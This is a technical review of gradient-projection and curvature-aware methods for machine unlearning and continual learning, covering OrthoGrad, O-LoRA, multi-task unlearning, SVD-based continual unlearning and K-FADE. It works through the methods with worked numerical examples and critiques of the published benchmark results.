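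Each stored direction has one number for every model parameter, so 200 directions for a model with seven billion parameters would contain 1.4 trillion numbers. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) describes storing the gradients of all samples as prohibitive in deep learning. GPM's stored layer bases are orders of magnitude smaller. OGD's gradients are also computed at the end of the old task, so they are accurate only while the parameters stay close to their values at that point. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made OGD worse for this reason.

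They tested OGD on five versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. After training on each in turn, OGD scored 79.5 per cent on the first version, ordinary training scored 60.6, and A-GEM, which protects only the average loss, scored 85.5. Averaged over all five versions, the scores were 88.4 for OGD, 79.6 for ordinary training and 89.4 for A-GEM. OGD's 200 protected directions therefore worked no better than A-GEM's one in this test, probably because A-GEM stores 200 examples instead of 200 gradients and recalculates its gradient from them as the model changes.

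### Recomputing the subspace at every step

A developer with some retained data can also recalculate the gradients during training. *Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) does this with OrthoGrad, a method designed for small retain sets.

They start from an ideal in which unlearning changes none of the N individual retained losses. In a model with d parameters, if the N loss gradients are linearly independent, the parameter settings that satisfy this condition form a smooth surface of dimension d − N. The directions that lie along the surface at any point are exactly those at right angles to all N gradients. Following the surface would mean computing every retained gradient at every step, so OrthoGrad uses a batch:

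1. Compute the average gradient g_f of the loss on a batch of forget data.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each of the k examples in a retain batch, and place them side by side in a matrix.
3. Apply a QR decomposition, which turns the columns of the matrix into an orthonormal basis, as Gram–Schmidt does.
4. Subtract from g_f its components along the basis, leaving g_f⊥.
5. Ascend along (1 − α)g_f⊥ and descend along αḡ_r, where ḡ_r is the average retain gradient and α is between 0 and 1.

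The last step mixes projection with a weighted sum. It lowers the average loss on the retain batch but no longer guarantees that each individual loss stays the same. OrthoGrad also protects only the current batch and relies on later batches to cover the rest of the retain set.

To compare protecting individual examples with protecting their average, Shamsian and colleagues made Whisper-Tiny, a speech-recognition model, unable to transcribe one speaker. The table gives the percentage of words the model got wrong, averaged over five speakers, with the standard deviation. The original model got 11.1 per cent wrong on the general test set and 10.1 per cent on new recordings of the speakers. A good result is a low error rate on the test set and a high error rate on the speaker's recordings.

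| Version | Test set | New recordings of the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 29.4 ± 14.1 | 64.3 ± 35.5 |
| Individual gradients | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 7.0 |
| Average gradient, LoRA | 41.2 ± 25.7 | 63.3 ± 35.4 |
| Individual gradients, LoRA | 16.4 ± 0.3 | 81.2 ± 24.0 |
| Individual gradients, LoRA, retain gradient added | 14.0 ± 0.6 | 98.5 ± 3.3 |

Without LoRA, projecting away from individual gradients instead of the average gradient lowered the average test error only slightly, but made results far more consistent across speakers. Projecting away from the average worked for some speakers and failed badly for others. With LoRA, using individual gradients cut the error by more than half. The advantage was much smaller when the task was to forget random CIFAR-10 images. At almost the same level of forgetting, test accuracy was 71.8 per cent with individual gradients and 70.1 per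 cent with the average gradient. With LoRA, the figures were 72.0 and 71.4 per cent.

OrthoGrad also worked with a small or mismatched retain set. On ImageNet, with 5,000 random pictures to forget and only 10,000 to retain, test accuracy fell from 69.8 to 67.6 per cent. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures dropped to 70.0 per cent, close to the target of 69.8. GDR-GMA, a method that projects average gradients, had a test accuracy of 67.0 per cent but overshot the forgetting target.

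In another test, a CIFAR-10 classifier had to forget a whole class with a retain set of similar pictures from ImageNet. Test accuracy fell from 82.0 per cent to 68.9 with OrthoGrad and 56.7 with GDR-GMA. SSD, which weakens the parameters most closely tied to the forget set, kept more accuracy than OrthoGrad when ImageNet classifiers had to forget a class.

The separate gradients make each step slower and take more memory. On a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, random forgetting took 2,657 seconds with OrthoGrad and 1,105 with GDR-GMA. LoRA reduced the number of trainable parameters to 884,000, which cut the computation for the QR decomposition almost a hundredfold and the computation per step by 40 per cent.

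### Choosing between the methods

The choice of method depends largely on what data the developer still has. PGU needs only layer statistics from the original training, and ZS-PAG needs only the forget set, but their published tests cover image classifiers. KUDA and NSRU need retained text before unlearning starts to estimate their subspaces, and they also use it in a retain loss. OrthoGrad and gradient-surgery methods such as GRU and SAGO need some retained data at every step. GRU checks for conflict before it projects, but none of the subspace methods do, so they can also remove changes that would have improved performance on the retained data.

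| Method | What it protects | When it projects | What it stores | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient surgery (GRU) | Average retain loss, to first order | Only on conflict | One running-average gradient | Averaging rate, limit on update length |
| GPM | Layer outputs along the main input directions of earlier tasks | Every step | A basis per layer, which grows with each task | Share of energy |
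| PGU | Layer outputs along the main input directions of retained data | Every step | Directions and singular values for the full training set | Share of the summed singular values |
| ZS-PAG | Layer outputs on stand-ins for the other classes | Every step | A combined basis per layer | Number of stand-ins per class |
| KUDA | Outputs of one matrix in each chosen layer on retained text | Every step | A projection matrix per chosen layer | Cut-off τ |
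| NSRU | Outputs of the adapted modules on retained text | Always, inside the adapter | Up to 128 directions per module | Share of energy, cap on directions |
| OGD | Correct-class logits on stored examples, to first order | Every step | One model-length gradient per example | Number of gradients, learning rate |
| OrthoGrad | Each loss in the current retain batch, to first order, before it adds the retain gradient | Every step | Retained examples, but no gradients between steps | Batch size, weight α |

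## Giving each task its own subspace

A projection can also confine an update to a chosen subspace instead of keeping it out of one. If each task's updates stay in a separate subspace, a developer might be able to make a model forget something in one task without affecting the others. *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to vision models that perform several tasks with one shared network.

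### Forgetting an image for one task or for all

In most unlearning research, a training example belongs either to the forget set or to the retain set. In a multi-task dataset, however, each image has a label for every task. Full-task unlearning removes all of an image's labels, while partial-task unlearning removes only the labels for selected tasks and keeps the rest. For example, a company might have to stop using a photograph to identify people but still be allowed to use it to recognise actions. Huang and colleagues mention removing one task for all images, so that the model loses that ability altogether, but they do not study it.

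A partial-task request divides the labels into four groups:

| | Forgotten tasks | Retained tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten images | Forget set, D_f | D_r^task |
| Retained images | D_r^inst | D_r^clean |

Suppose 100 photographs each have three labels, for object regions, depth and surface direction, and the developer must remove the depth labels of ten. The forget set then has 10 labels, D_r^task has 20, D_r^inst has 90 and D_r^clean has 180. If the developer must instead remove the ten photographs from all three tasks, the forget set has 30 labels and the other 270 are all in D_r^inst, because there are no retained tasks.

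Huang and colleagues call damage to D_r^task "task-level interference" and damage to D_r^inst "instance-level interference". In their preliminary experiments, single-task unlearning methods reduced performance on the retain set by up to 25 per cent.

Their Theorem 1 relates both kinds of interference to the gradients. Let θ* be the original model's parameters, θ_r the parameters after retraining without the forget set, and ρ the number of forget labels divided by the number of retained labels. For a retained label with loss ℓ,

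ℓ(θ_r) − ℓ(θ*) ≈ ρ ∇ℓ(θ_r)ᵀ H_r⁻¹ ∇L_f(θ_r),

where H_r is the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss at θ_r. The approximation leaves out terms of order ρ². The proof uses the fact that the gradient of L_r + ρL_f is zero at θ*, while the gradient of L_r is zero at θ_r. Comparing the two conditions gives θ_r − θ* ≈ ρH_r⁻¹∇L_f, and the inner product of this shift with the label's own gradient gives the change in its loss.

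Because of the inverse of H_r, retraining moves the parameters furthest in the directions where the retain loss is flattest. If ρ = 0.1, H_r = diag(10, 1) and ∇L_f = (2, 2), the parameters move by (0.02, 0.2). The loss rises by 0.02 on a retained label with gradient (1, 0) and by 0.2 on one with gradient (0, 1), although both gradients have the same inner product with ∇L_f.

Theorem 1 describes the effect of retraining, so a perfectly unlearned model should also show the changes in loss it predicts. In full-task unlearning, D_r^inst is the whole retain set, and these changes cancel out across it to first order because the average retain gradient is zero at θ_r. The damage that Huang and colleagues saw in their preliminary experiments must therefore come largely from how the unlearning methods update the model, which the theorem does not cover.

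### Separate subspaces in LoRA

The idea of keeping tasks apart inside LoRA comes from continual learning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, wanted the protection of orthogonal gradient descent without the cost of storing gradients. Their method, O-LoRA, trains a new adapter for each task and freezes the earlier ones. The adapter for task t is A_tB_t, where A_t is the tall matrix on the left, and training adds the penalty

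λ Σ_{i<t} ‖A_iᵀA_t‖².

The penalty is zero when every column of the new A_t is at right angles to every column of each earlier A_i. O-LoRA relies on the hypothesis that these earlier columns already capture the old tasks' gradient directions, and does not estimate those directions from data.

In the main tests, a T5-large language model learned a sequence of five text-classification datasets, then a sequence of 15. The table gives the model's average accuracy across all the datasets after it learned the last one.

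| Training | 5 datasets | 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on each dataset in turn | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| A new adapter for each dataset, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| All datasets at once | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Using a new adapter for each dataset produced most of the improvement, and the penalty added another 9.4 and 8.4 percentage points.

O-LoRA can still change the model's behaviour on old tasks. For an input x from an old task, the new adapter adds A_tB_tx to the layer's output. When the penalty is zero, this addition is orthogonal to what the old adapter adds, but it need not be zero. Gradient Projection Memory measures the old tasks' inputs first, which lets it make the change zero for the inputs it protects.

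Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection*, train one shared adapter on several tasks at once. Their method, Ortho-LoRA, applies PCGrad separately to the gradients of LoRA's two matrices, A and B, so tasks that conflict in one matrix can still share useful updates in the other. It doesn't reserve directions for any task. Yang and colleagues argue that LoRA makes conflict more frequent because it leaves fewer dimensions in which the tasks' gradients can stay separate.

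Yang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, detecting paraphrases and classifying sentiment. Separate adapters averaged 89.9, a shared adapter 88.4 and Ortho-LoRA 89.6. Ortho-LoRA recovered 80 per cent of the loss from sharing, although the figure in the abstract is 95 per cent. Its advantage over the shared adapter shrank from 1.3 points at rank 4 to 0.7 at rank 32. This fits the argument about low rank, but they did not measure how often the gradients conflicted. Training with Ortho-LoRA took 1.4 times as long.

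### How the multi-task method works

Huang and colleagues combine reserved subspaces with gradient surgery. They freeze a trained weight matrix W* and learn one low-rank change for all tasks:

W = W* + BAᵀ.

A and B each have 16 columns, so the rank is 16. Each task t has a basis U_t, a matrix with 16 rows and s orthonormal columns, and a projector P_t = U_tU_tᵀ. One update goes as follows.

1. Compute the gradients of the loss on the forget set and on each of the three retained groups, with respect to both A and B.
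2. Project them onto the task's subspace by multiplying each gradient matrix on the right by P_t.
3. Subtract from the forget gradient its component along the retain gradient for D_r^clean, then repeat this for D_r^inst and D_r^task. The result depends on the order.
4. Descend along the sum of the retain gradients with weight 1, and ascend along the remaining forget gradient with weight 0.1.
5. Adjust the bases to reduce the overlap penalty, Σ‖U_tᵀU_t'‖² over all pairs of different tasks.

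At the end, the developer adds BAᵀ to W*. Step 3 removes the shared component whether or not the gradients conflict. The method does not use the curvature H_r, although Huang and colleagues prove that the best forgetting direction generally depends on it.

The projector P_t acts on the 16 columns of A and B, not on the layer's inputs or outputs. Suppose that for the first task, U_t consists of the first five columns of the 16 × 16 identity matrix. Multiplying by P_t then sets the other 11 columns of the gradients to zero, so the task trains only the first five columns of A and B. If the second task has the next five columns and the third task the five after that, the method trains three small adapters of rank five. Other orthogonal bases give the same structure after a rotation of the columns. Three tasks can have at most five directions each without overlapping.

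However, the model always adds all the small adapters together, so changing one task's columns changes the layer's output for any input those columns respond to. Every task uses that output. Huang and colleagues considered giving each task a separate adapter that the developer could remove later, but rejected this because information about the forgotten data could remain in the shared network and because separate adapters need more resources as the number of tasks grows.

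The method does not fit U_t to the data for task t. The projector changes the updates but plays no part in the model's predictions, so the task losses give no gradient for U_t. Only the overlap penalty can move the bases, and it pushes them apart without using any data. If they start at right angles, the penalty and its gradient are zero, and the bases never move. The published pseudocode initialises them without specifying how. Huang and colleagues say that source code accompanies the paper, but they do not link to it or report the value of s.

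### Why orthogonal updates can still interfere

Theorem 2 of Huang and colleagues limits the overlap between the projected gradients of two tasks. If no singular value of U_tᵀU_t' is larger than γ, then

|⟨∇_tP_t, ∇_t'P_t'⟩| ≤ γ‖∇_t‖‖∇_t'‖,

where ∇_t is the gradient for task t with respect to A or B, and the angle brackets denote the inner product of two matrices. When the subspaces are at right angles, γ is zero and so is the overlap.

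An update for task t can still harm task t'. The loss on t' depends on all the parameters, so to first order it changes by the inner product of the step with the full gradient of t', not the projected one. Suppose both tasks have the gradient (1, 1), and their subspaces are spanned by e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). Their projected gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal, but an ascent step of 0.1 along the first raises both losses by 0.1. Without projection, the step would have raised both by 0.2, so the projection has the same effect on the two losses as halving the learning rate.

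The step does no harm to the second task only if it is at right angles to that task's full gradient. A subspace chosen without using that gradient provides no such protection on average. If an s-dimensional subspace of r dimensions is chosen at random, projecting onto it multiplies both the expected forgetting and the expected interference by s/r. Taking smaller steps would have the same average first-order effect. In Chen and colleagues' house-number experiment, a random subspace did worse than no projection.

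Whether step 3 can protect the other tasks depends on which projector the method applies to their gradients. In the pseudocode, all the gradients in an update use the same P_t. The retained task's gradient in the example then becomes (1, 0), and subtracting the forget gradient's component along it leaves nothing. This protects the second task but prevents forgetting in the first. If each gradient instead uses its own task's projector, as in Theorem 2, keeping the bases apart disables step 3's protection. The retained gradient becomes (0, 1), the forget gradient has no component along it to subtract, and the second task's loss rises by 0.1.

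### Results on NYUv2 and Pascal

Huang and colleagues tested their method on NYUv2, the dataset of indoor scenes with three tasks, and on Pascal VOC, where the tasks are to classify the kinds of object in a photograph and detect where they are. The main model was ViT-L, a large vision transformer. In each of ten random splits, they set aside 10 per cent of the training images as the forget set and used 10 per cent of the rest as retained data during unlearning.

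The Unlearning Impact Score combines four measures for each task: performance on retained, forgotten and test images, and the success of a membership inference attack on the forgotten images. Each measure contributes its relative deviation from a reference model, |value − reference| / reference. The reference is the retrained model for a forgotten task and the original model for a retained task. The score sums the four deviations for each task and averages these sums over the tasks. A lower score is better.

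On full-task unlearning of NYUv2, the deviations for identifying object regions were 7.1, 1.2, 6.5 and 5.5 per cent, a total of 20.3. The totals for depth and surface direction were 21.7 and 23.9, and the average of the three totals is the published score of 22.0 per cent. This calculation follows the appendix, which uses the retrained model for every measure in full-task unlearning. The main text instead compares retained and test images with the original model, which would give 22.2.

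The first row of the table is computed with the same formula from the published measurements of the original model, before any unlearning. The competing methods include OrthoGrad, which projects away from individual retain gradients, and NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with training on retained data. Fisher and Influence use second-order estimates to find and change the parameters affected by the forget set. All figures are percentages.

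| Method | NYUv2, all tasks | NYUv2, object regions | NYUv2, depth | NYUv2, surfaces | Pascal, all tasks | Pascal, classification | Pascal, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, unchanged | 72.7 | 33.4 | 22.1 | 17.3 | 52.9 | 17.7 | 35.2 |
| NegGrad+ | 30.5 | 34.3 | 22.5 | 27.9 | 52.5 | 53.4 | 68.8 |
| Fisher | 99.6 | 74.0 | 79.1 | 71.3 | 66.3 | 55.1 | 84.8 |
| Influence | 77.0 | 59.8 | 43.4 | 30.4 | 61.0 | 81.5 | 61.7 |
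| SSD | 97.5 | 115.4 | 77.9 | 116.7 | 35.8 | 67.7 | 69.6 |
| OrthoGrad | 28.6 | 33.8 | 20.7 | 23.5 | 37.6 | 50.7 | 43.0 |
| SCRUB | 37.2 | 29.7 | 27.3 | 26.2 | 46.8 | 47.0 | 41.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | 22.0 | 15.4 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 22.9 | 17.0 | 19.2 |

The method of Huang and colleagues had the best score in every setting. In full-task unlearning, it clearly improved on both the original model and the best competing method. Its lead in partial-task unlearning is less impressive than it looks, because the competing methods did worse on average than an unchanged model. The best of them in each setting averaged 24.6 per cent on NYUv2 and 44.1 on Pascal, where lower is better, while an unchanged model would have scored 24.2 and 26.4. An unchanged model scores well because the score averages deviation over all tasks, and the retained tasks have none. On Pascal classification, the new method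 scored only 0.7 points better than an unchanged model.

Full-task unlearning still lowered test performance on NYUv2. With the new method, the overlap between predicted and true object regions fell from 75.6 to 70.3 per cent, compared with 69.7 for OrthoGrad and 75.2 for retraining. The new method's lead over OrthoGrad was larger for surface direction, where test accuracy was 54.4 per cent for the new method, 49.8 for OrthoGrad and 59.6 for retraining.

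Partial-task unlearning mostly affected the task it targeted. When the model had to forget depth labels, its depth accuracy on the affected images fell from 86.0 to 71.3 per cent, compared with 68.9 for the retrained model. On the same images, performance on object regions rose slightly, from 93.4 to 94.1 per cent, and accuracy on surface direction fell from 67.4 to 63.1 per cent.

Forgetting one task's labels does not hide that an image was in the training set. After the model unlearned surface direction, the membership attack on the same images' object labels, which the method had continued to train on, scored 0.986 out of 1, up from 0.972 in the original model. Hiding that an image was used for training therefore requires full-task unlearning.

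The results also held with another vision transformer, Swin-L. The method scored 14.6 per cent on full-task unlearning, against 31.2 for the best competing method. Its average over the partial-task settings was 11.2, against 36.0 for the best competitors and 22.2 for an unchanged model. When Huang and colleagues increased the forget set to half of the NYUv2 training images, their method scored about 20 to 25 per cent with ViT-L, while SCRUB exceeded 200 per cent in three of the four settings.

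These results depend on a stopping rule that a developer could not normally use. Huang and colleagues chose the checkpoint at which the membership attack's score was closest to its score on the retrained model. A developer would have to retrain the model first to know that score. The rule also improves the method's impact score, because the membership attack is one of the four measures in it.

### Which parts of the method mattered

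Each ablation removes one part of the method, but the ablations' names do not match those of the data groups. "Without Task" removes the constraints from D_r^inst (the forgotten task's labels on retained images), and "Without Inst" removes those from D_r^task (the other tasks' labels on forgotten images). The table lists what each version removes and its impact score on NYUv2 with ViT-L.

| Version | All tasks | Object regions | Depth | Surfaces |
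|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 22.0 | 16.0 | 12.7 | 12.4 |
| No task projection | 30.8 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| No constraints from the same task on retained images | 164.4 | 76.6 | 37.0 | 58.7 |
| No constraints from other tasks on forgotten images | – | 22.1 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
| No constraints from other tasks on retained images | – | 23.6 | 15.5 | 14.1 |

Two of the full method's scores differ slightly from those in the main results, which were 15.4 for object regions and 12.3 for depth.

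Removing the same-task constraints did by far the most damage. In full-task unlearning, these constraints cover every retained label, so without them the method had no retained data to protect. The overlap for object regions on retained images fell from 87 per cent with the full method to 26 per cent. Ju and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models.

Task projection improved the score by 4.5 to 8.8 points, but the tests do not show why. Projection also shortens the forgetting step, which could explain the gain, and some of the results fit that explanation. In full-task unlearning without projection, depth accuracy on the forgotten images fell to 63.5 per cent, below the retrained model's 68.9. With projection, it fell only to 77.2. Accuracy on surface direction followed the same pattern, but the overlap for object regions did not. Huang and colleagues did not compare their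 separate bases with a smaller weight on forgetting, or with one basis shared by all tasks. Either comparison would help to show whether the separation itself matters.

### Separate subspaces for successive requests

Deletion requests arrive over time, and each new update can undo the forgetting from earlier ones. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts O-LoRA's penalty to this problem. Its method, O³, needs no retained data and trains a language model to refuse questions about the forgotten data or answer them at random. A separate detector estimates how closely each prompt resembles the forgotten data and sets the adapter's strength accordingly.

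O-LoRA freezes its old adapters, whereas O³ keeps training the same one. The penalty pushes the matrix A for a new request away from its value after the previous request. If the penalty reached zero, the adapter would use none of the previous request's directions and could lose that request's effect. Gao and colleagues weight the penalty at only 0.1, so it discourages overlap without preventing it.

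Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, make the separation exact. For each request k, they train an adapter A_kB_k to recognise the class that the model must forget, then subtract it from the base weights:

W = W_base − λ(A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + …).

If the adapters use the same directions, the subtractions can accumulate and damage other classes. After each request, the method therefore runs an SVD on the adapter, finds its main input directions and removes them from the space available to later adapters. If P is the projector onto the remaining space, there are two ways to use it:

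- Project afterwards: train A_k freely, then replace it with PA_k.
- Project during training: use PA_kB_k in the model from the start, so that training can adjust to the restriction.

For example, a layer has two inputs and one output. An earlier request has used the direction (1, 0), and a new adapter must add 1 to the output for the input (2, 1). The smallest weights that do this are (0.4, 0.2). Projecting them after training leaves (0, 0.2), which adds only 0.2. Projecting during training gives (0, 1), which adds the full 1. As a side effect, the larger weight also changes the output for a retained input of (0, 1) by 1 instead of 0.2.

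Rahulamathavan and colleagues prove that projection during training always keeps the gradient of A_k in the remaining space. The restriction also holds with any optimiser, because the model contains PA_k and any part of A_k outside that space has no effect. The null-space adapter of Ju and colleagues has the same advantage.

In the larger test, a ResNet-20 classifier had to forget CIFAR-100 classes one after another. Its accuracy before unlearning was 60.4 per cent. The table compares unprojected adapters, adapters projected during training, and a router that keeps all the adapters and chooses between them for each image. The subtraction is at full strength (λ = 1), and each cell gives accuracy on retained classes, then on forgotten ones.

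| Requests | No projection | Projection during training | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 / 0.0 | 58.0 / 33.8 | 59.8 / 51.2 |
| 10 | 37.6 / 1.2 | 57.2 / 48.4 | 59.6 / 57.0 |
| 20 | 25.2 / 0.3 | 58.2 / 48.0 | 60.5 / 55.0 |
| 30 | 12.7 / 0.8 | 58.1 / 53.8 | 59.5 / 59.1 |

Projection protected the retained classes, but the model hardly forgot the others. After 30 requests, its accuracy on the classes it was meant to forget was still 53.8 per cent. When there were only a few requests, a weaker subtraction without projection worked better. With five requests and λ = 0.5, the unprojected adapters kept 56.2 per cent accuracy on the retained classes and cut accuracy on the classes to be forgotten to 5.6 per cent.

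Limited space explains part of the failure. The adapters change only the final layer, which has 64 inputs, and each adapter has rank 4, so at most 16 full-rank adapters can be orthogonal to one another. Rahulamathavan and colleagues report that the available space stopped shrinking at about the 16th request, with about 23 dimensions left. If each request had used four new dimensions, none would have remained by then. But forgetting was already weak after ten requests, when at least 24 dimensions were free, so lack of space was not the only cause.

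The experiments do not show that projecting during training works better than projecting afterwards. The CIFAR-100 results include no figures for projection afterwards. In a smaller test of forgetting three handwritten digits, both versions kept accuracy on the other digits stable and reduced accuracy on the forgotten ones to between 10 and 50 per cent.

The constraint guarantees that the adapters respond to different input directions, but not that they never interfere with earlier requests, as Rahulamathavan and colleagues say it does. An image whose features lie along several of those directions still activates several adapters, so a later adapter can change the answer for a class the model has already forgotten. With 100 classes and only 64 dimensions, the classes cannot all have features at right angles to each other.

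In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to methods that give each request its own parameters. Every input passes through the whole network, so separate parameters can still have overlapping effects. Their method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), builds its subspaces from data instead. After each request, it records the layer inputs produced by the forget set, keeps their main directions and discards the data. It then projects later updates away from those directions, as Gradient Projection Memory does for earlier tasks.

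COP projects both the unlearning gradient and the retain gradient, because training on retained data could otherwise restore what the model had forgotten. As with other projections based on layer inputs, the protection can be exact for examples whose inputs lie inside the stored subspaces, but only if the projection is applied to the final step, after any rescaling by Adam. COP stores only the main directions, so some drift remains possible, and paraphrases of the forgotten text may fall outside the protected space. On TOFU and RWKU, Belieni and colleagues found that COP kept more of the model's utility than the same unlearning objectives without projection, without weakening forgetting. O³ did not maintain both forgetting and utility as requests accumulated.

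## Damage that passes through an exact projection

Retained behaviour can get worse even when the projection is computed correctly. Making the step orthogonal to the retain gradient removes the first-order change in the retain loss, but not the effect of curvature. The optimiser can also alter the step after the projection, and the projection does not protect abilities missing from the retained sample.

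### Curvature and finite steps

To second order, a step d changes the retain loss by

L_r(θ + d) − L_r(θ) ≈ g_r·d + ½ dᵀH_r d,

where H_r is the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss. Projection makes the linear term zero. The curvature term remains, and it is positive whenever the loss bends upwards along d.

In the introduction's two-parameter example, the projected step was (0, 0.4). Suppose the retain loss near the starting point is 2x + 5y², which has the same gradient, (2, 0), at that point. The projected step then raises the loss by 5 × 0.4² = 0.8, more than the 0.6 increase that projection had removed.

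Smaller steps reduce this damage because the curvature term shrinks with the square of the step. If the developer recomputes g_r and projects again before each one, ten steps a tenth as long add at most 0.008 each, or 0.08 in total. The repeated projections also shorten the later steps, so the model forgets somewhat less. If the developer keeps using the old g_r, the ten steps add up to the original step of (0, 0.4) and do the same damage, 0.8.

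In training, curvature damage appears as a retain loss that slowly rises even though the measured inner product between each step and g_r is zero. Halving the learning rate cuts the rise per step to about a quarter. If the rise only halves, the steps are causing some first-order damage.

To avoid the drift entirely, OrthoGrad would have to stay on the surface where the retained losses keep their starting values. Shamsian and colleagues mention that this could be done by moving along the surface or by taking a straight step and then bringing the parameters back to it. OrthoGrad takes straight steps without the correction.

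LoRA introduces curvature even in a linear layer, because it multiplies two trained matrices. If each matrix is a single number equal to 1, changing one by 0.1 and the other by −0.1 leaves their product unchanged to first order, but the actual product falls to 0.99.

### Near a minimum of the retain loss

Unlearning usually starts after training has already made g_r small, so the gradient measured on a batch is mostly noise. Suppose the true g_r has length 0.1, and the batch adds noise of length 1 at right angles to both g_r and the forgetting step. Projecting away from the measured gradient removes only 1 per cent of the first-order harm.

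Huang and colleagues add a small constant ε to the denominator of the projection formula to avoid dividing by zero. They prove that a fraction ε / (‖g_r‖² + ε) of the original overlap with g_r remains after projection. This fraction is one half when ‖g_r‖² equals ε, and it approaches one as g_r approaches zero, so the projection then removes almost none of the overlap.

A developer can use curvature to choose a better direction. Proposition 1 of Huang and colleagues considers all steps δ that raise the forget loss by a chosen amount γ to first order, and finds the one that does least damage at a retain minimum:

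minimise ½ δᵀH_r δ subject to g_f·δ = γ.

At the solution, H_rδ must be a multiple of g_f, which gives

δ* = γ H_r⁻¹g_f / (g_fᵀH_r⁻¹g_f).

Like retraining, the step moves furthest in the directions where the retain loss is flattest. Following g_f directly is optimal only if g_f is an eigenvector of H_r, meaning that multiplying it by H_r does not change its direction.

Suppose the retain loss is ½(x² + 100y²), the model is at the origin, and g_f = (1, 1). A step of (0.05, 0.05) along g_f gives a forget gain of 0.1 and raises the retain loss by 0.126, almost all of it from the steep y direction. The curvature-aware step of about (0.099, 0.001) gives the same gain and raises the retain loss by only 0.005.

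Once the model has left the minimum, projection can move it along a similar route if the gradients are exact and the steps are very small. A first step to (0.01, 0.01) raises the retain loss to 0.005 and makes g_r equal to (0.01, 1). From there, projection blocks nearly all movement in y, and the model can reach a forget gain of 0.101 by following the curve of constant retain loss. A large first step or a noisy g_r would remove this advantage.

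*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) studies models with so many parameters that they fit all the retained data perfectly. Like OGD, its method protects the model's outputs instead of its losses. It keeps the parameter change orthogonal to the outputs' gradients on retained data and searches for the simplest model that meets this constraint.

For a squared-error loss, this constraint also removes the curvature term. At a perfect fit, dᵀH_r d is the sum of (∇f·d)² over the retained outputs f, so it is zero when d is orthogonal to every output gradient. The method works only if some nonzero d is orthogonal to all of these gradients. The loss ½(x² + 100y²), for example, comes from two retained outputs, x and 10y, whose gradients span the whole plane, so no step is permitted.

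### A curvature-aware step for language models

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. They measure damage by the KL divergence, which is how far the new model's predictions on retained text differ from the original's. It starts at zero, its minimum, so its linear term vanishes and only ½ dᵀGd remains. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which approximates curvature using first derivatives of the model's outputs. Their method, K-FADE, raises the forget loss by stepping along G⁻¹g_f.

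For one 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, G would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, far too many to store. K-FADE treats each layer separately and approximates its part of G with two small matrices: A, the average of aaᵀ over the layer's inputs a, and S, the corresponding average for the gradients at the layer's output. Together they have 34 million entries. If the layer's forget gradient is the matrix ∇W, the step is S⁻¹∇W A⁻¹.

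The factor A⁻¹ in K-FADE acts as a gradual version of the layer-input projection in Projected-Gradient Unlearning. It shrinks the update along each input direction according to how large the retained inputs' components are in that direction, whereas the projection removes some directions completely.

G is often nearly singular, so K-FADE inverts G + λI, where the "damping" λ is a positive constant. If λ is too large, the step moves back towards plain g_f. In the example with curvatures of 1 and 100, the undamped step is a hundred times longer in x than in y. With λ = 100, it is only about twice as long.

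To remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, McKinney and colleagues took eight steps, four for biosecurity and four for cybersecurity, and re-estimated the curvature each time. They compared K-FADE with RMU and with ELM, which steers the model's output distribution and penalises changes on retained text. The last column gives the average KL divergence per token on answers to 30,000 general instructions. Lower is better in every column except MMLU.

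| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Change in other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 0.029 |

K-FADE produced about as much forgetting as the other methods and changed unrelated answers much less, although its MMLU score was no better than RMU's. The comparison includes no projection method, so it does not show whether curvature works better than projection.

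### Projecting away from several gradients in turn

When a developer protects several losses, projecting the step away from each gradient in turn can bring back harm that an earlier projection removed. Suppose two retained losses have gradients g₁ = (1, 0, 0) and g₂ = (1, 1, 0), and the proposed step is along v = (1, −2, 3). Per unit of step size, v raises the first loss by 1 and lowers the second by 1.

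Projecting v away from g₁ gives (0, −2, 3), which leaves the first loss unchanged. Projecting the result away from g₂ gives (1, −1, 3), which raises the first loss by 1, as v did, and cancels the improvement in the second loss.

Joint projection avoids this. Place the gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix C and compute

v − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀv.

The result is (0, 0, 3), which changes neither loss to first order. Building an orthonormal basis first, as OGD does with Gram–Schmidt, gives the same result. Repeating the two separate projections also converges to it. A second round gives (0.5, −0.5, 3), and each further round halves the remaining error.

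In partial-task unlearning, Huang and colleagues project the unlearning update away from the gradients of three retained groups, one after another. The result is guaranteed to be orthogonal only to the last gradient, the one for the other tasks' labels on the forgotten images. Projecting away from all three at once would require only inverting a 3 × 3 matrix. Full-task unlearning has a single retained group, so the problem does not arise.

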